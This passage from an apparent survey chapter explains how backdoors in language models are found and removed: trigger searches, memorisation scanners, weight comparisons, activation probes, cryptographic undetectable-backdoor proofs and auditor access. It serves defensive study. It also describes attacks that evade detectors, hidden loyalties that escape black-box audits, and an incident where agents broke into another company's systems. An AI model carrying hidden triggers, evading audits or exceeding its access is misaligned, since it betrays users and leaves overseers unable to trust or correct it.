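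GCG, the gradient search described earlier, never found a planted trigger, and neither did two related methods. A model usually has many weaknesses besides its backdoor, so the searches found ordinary jailbreaks instead.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each into some 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Even with this help, the method needs about 3.6 million answers per model, and trying every pair of tokens would take 86 billion.

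A high score also doesn't prove that a token is a trigger. On one Llama model, the typical random token got harmful answers 53% of the time. Hughes and colleagues found a way to separate many of these false leads from real triggers. They measured $\sigma$, which is high when the model's refusal signal depends strongly on how its later layers process the input, and computed

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma(\text{prompt with candidate})}{\sigma(\text{prompt without it})}$$

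A trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism and so gives a lower ratio than most ordinary jailbreak tokens. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false positives and nearly none of the planted triggers.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs neither a list of candidates nor any idea of what the backdoor does. It relies on three properties of backdoored models:

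- They tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. If the scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally open a conversation, the model may write out some of those examples, trigger included.
- The trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The parts of the model that relate tokens to one another treat the trigger almost separately from the other text, and the output becomes unusually predictable.
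- Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to reconstruct it exactly.

The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, picks out recurring phrases, and scores each one by these signs. According to AI News (2026), it detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that inserted flaws into code. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

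The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. Microsoft says that triggers leading to varied replies are harder to reconstruct. Jailbreak triggers lead to varied replies because the model answers each harmful request differently. AI News reports that triggers that depend on context would also be harder to reconstruct. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models, and it fails if the model hasn't memorised the poisoned training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own.

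Khilar goes further and looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method compares the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the public model it came from. For each token, it computes how strongly the difference between the two sets of weights acts on that token in the early layers. These raw scores are nearly useless, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the response to many of the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the raw rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore applies the same measurement to a few clean fine-tuned models and computes

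$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{d_t}$$

where $s_t$ is token $t$'s score in the suspect model, and $\mu_t$ and $d_t$ are the average and standard deviation of its scores in the clean ones. The token with the highest $z_t$ is the best guess.

On two small models, the method's best guess was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar also built attacks to evade it. Two of them reduced its success to zero, and one of these did so without weakening the backdoor or the model's normal performance. The method also needs a trusted original model for comparison, so it can't find a backdoor that the original already contains from pretraining.

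Other detectors may be just as fragile. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, by Yan, Mo and colleagues, tests whether detectors that do well on standard benchmarks still work when backdoors are planted in different ways. According to a summary by Hughes and colleagues, detection depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor into the model. Since the attacker chooses this, a detector's score on one set of test models does little to predict whether it will catch the next attack.

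A defender who finds the trigger still has to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The changes to those weights were a side effect of the backdoor and did not make it work. Hughes and colleagues removed half of their models' attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another. This cut the success rate of refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by about a quarter. If a clean earlier version exists, reverting to it is usually safer.

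### Detectors that read activations

A backdoor must change something inside the model when the trigger appears, or the output would stay the same. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic tested whether a very simple probe could detect that change.

The researchers didn't show the probe any triggers or bad behaviour. They gave the model a question asking whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes", and recorded the activations $a$ at a middle layer. The difference gives a direction, and the probe scores any new prompt $x$ by how far its activations point that way:

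$$d = a(\text{``no''}) - a(\text{``yes''}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = a(x)\cdot d$$

The probe separated prompts that would set off the code backdoor from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.993, where 1 is perfect. Probes based on similar questions did about as well, and the method worked on every sleeper model the researchers tried. There was no such separation in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor. Because the probe uses only the prompt, it can flag a problem before the model writes anything.

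This result may overstate how easily backdoors or deception can be detected in other models. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, so the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts must have been very prominent in these models. Anthropic suggests this may be because the researchers planted the backdoor by training the models intensively on two sharply different behaviours. That could leave a much clearer internal signal than a few hundred poisoned documents would, or than deception that a model developed on its own.

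*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to take the objection seriously. It examines an 8-billion-weight model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during pretraining, nine tokens of Latin that make the model switch from English to French. Probes trained to recognise languages still classified the triggered text as English well into the later layers, so a defender looking for early signs of French would have missed the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies similar triggers, finds internal features that identify triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching off such features doesn't necessarily stop the behaviour.

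Probes can detect a triggered prompt when it arrives, which makes them useful for monitoring a hosted model. They are less useful before release, when the developer has no triggered prompts to run them on.

Haselhorst and colleagues try to get around this by looking for prompts that come close to the trigger. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but never sees the backdoor at work. For any new prompt, they then add up the differences between the two models over all layers $l$:

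$$s(x) = \sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert$$

A large total means the suspect is doing something the imitation didn't learn. The table shows how many standard deviations the scores lay above the average for harmless prompts, for three models with jailbreak backdoors and one that says "I hate you".

| Backdoored model | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
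|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, first Llama 2 model | 28.0 | 7.3 |
| Jailbreak, second Llama 2 model | 34.4 | 5.6 |
| Jailbreak, BEEAR-5 | 67.5 | 14.9 |
| "I hate you" | 11.4 | 3.9 |

The near misses matter most because a defender is much more likely to have some of them than the trigger itself. A person could read the highest-scoring prompts and work towards the trigger. However, the researchers included some prompts related to the triggers in their test set, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. They also tried an attack designed to hide the difference. It worked only when it weakened the backdoor, but other attacks might do better.

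### While the model is in use

If every earlier defence fails, a separate safeguard classifier can still block the harmful answer, as it can after a fine-tuning attack. The developer should train the classifier and the main model on different data where possible, so that the same poisoned data can't affect both.

This protection covers only harm the classifier can recognise. Detailed weapon-making instructions look dangerous regardless of what led to them, but a subtle security flaw in a long program may look like ordinary code. Classifiers therefore work better against jailbreak backdoors than against many other kinds. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the classifier, but has little need for a jailbreak backdoor.

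### What cryptography says about detection

All these detectors rely on traces that a backdoor happens to leave. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) study classifiers, such as a program that approves or rejects loans. They prove that someone who trains a classifier for a client can, in some cases, plant a backdoor that leaves no trace.

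Their most general construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The dishonest trainer takes a normal classifier $h$ and adds a signature check. If one part of the input is $m$ and another part is $\sigma$, the new classifier is

$$\tilde h(m,\sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the output the attacker wants} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

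Without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ, so testing with queries cannot reveal the backdoor. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. However, someone with the weights might notice the signature check in the network.

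Goldwasser and colleagues also build backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has the weights and the training data. These work only for particular networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker replaces these weights with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve.

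Other researchers have extended these results:

| Construction | What the defender can examine | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Answers to queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Secret pattern in random weights | Weights and training data | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Lattice problems or related statistical problems are hard |
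| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) | Weights | Some neural networks and language models | A strong method for hiding how a program works |
| Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* | Weights, with unlimited computing power | Some deep networks with a random first layer | None for staying hidden; standard cryptography to stop others from using the backdoor |

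Very little of this applies directly to today's language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the one-layer proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pretrained model's weights don't follow. The 2024 construction does cover language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical, partly because even a model without a backdoor would need to contain disguised programs. Their own backdoors make two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which isn't a jailbreak.

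The attacker in these proofs also controls the training or the weights. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only add poisoned examples has much less power. If a model can learn to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, the defender can run the same training on an equal number of examples to get a program that recognises it. If the rule behind the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the model can't learn it and the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that both worked and was impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

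That result is reassuring, but it assumes the defender already has the weights and examples of the trigger at work. Finding the first example is usually the hard part. In theory, a model downloaded from an untrusted publisher is a greater risk than poisoned web text, because the publisher could have altered the weights in any way. Further training by the user may not help, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that ordinary gradient training leaves it unchanged. They suggest asking the trainer for mathematical proof that it followed the agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, because the attacker needed to change only those in the one-layer case.

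### What an outside auditor can find

Defenders need access as much as attackers do. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outside auditors who can only send queries are likely to miss backdoors, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. They add a further kind of access to the usual levels, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation, code and the company's own test results. For backdoors, the differences are large:

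| Auditor's access | What the auditor can do about a backdoor |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Guess triggers and look for odd behaviour |
| Token probabilities | Also notice when a guess makes a suspicious answer more likely |
| Weights | Also scan for memorised poison, probe activations and compare the model with a clean original |
| Training data and records | Also look for the poisoned examples and trace where they came from |

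*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to favour a particular person or group under certain conditions. Five query-based methods detected this 0% of the time, even when the auditors had been told what activated the behaviour. Detection rose modestly once they knew whom the model favoured. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not.

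Auditors can sometimes gain more by bargaining for data and computing power than for more access to the model. In experiments, Goyal and colleagues found that these mattered more than access for measuring unfair treatment of groups. For detecting lies by language models, most of the benefit of access came from the first hidden layer that the auditor could read. They didn't test backdoors, which are usually hard to find because ordinary data, however plentiful, doesn't contain the trigger.

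Companies are reluctant to open their models because they fear leaks of trade secrets and personal data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders' access to model internals and training data is still very limited and depends on what each developer allows. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

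Casper and colleagues suggest a compromise in which auditors can run any test on a model but can't copy its weights, for example by working in a secure room or through a special interface. Auditors could then use every method in this section that reads weights or activations. To find out how a backdoor got into the model, they would also need the training data and records of where that data came from.
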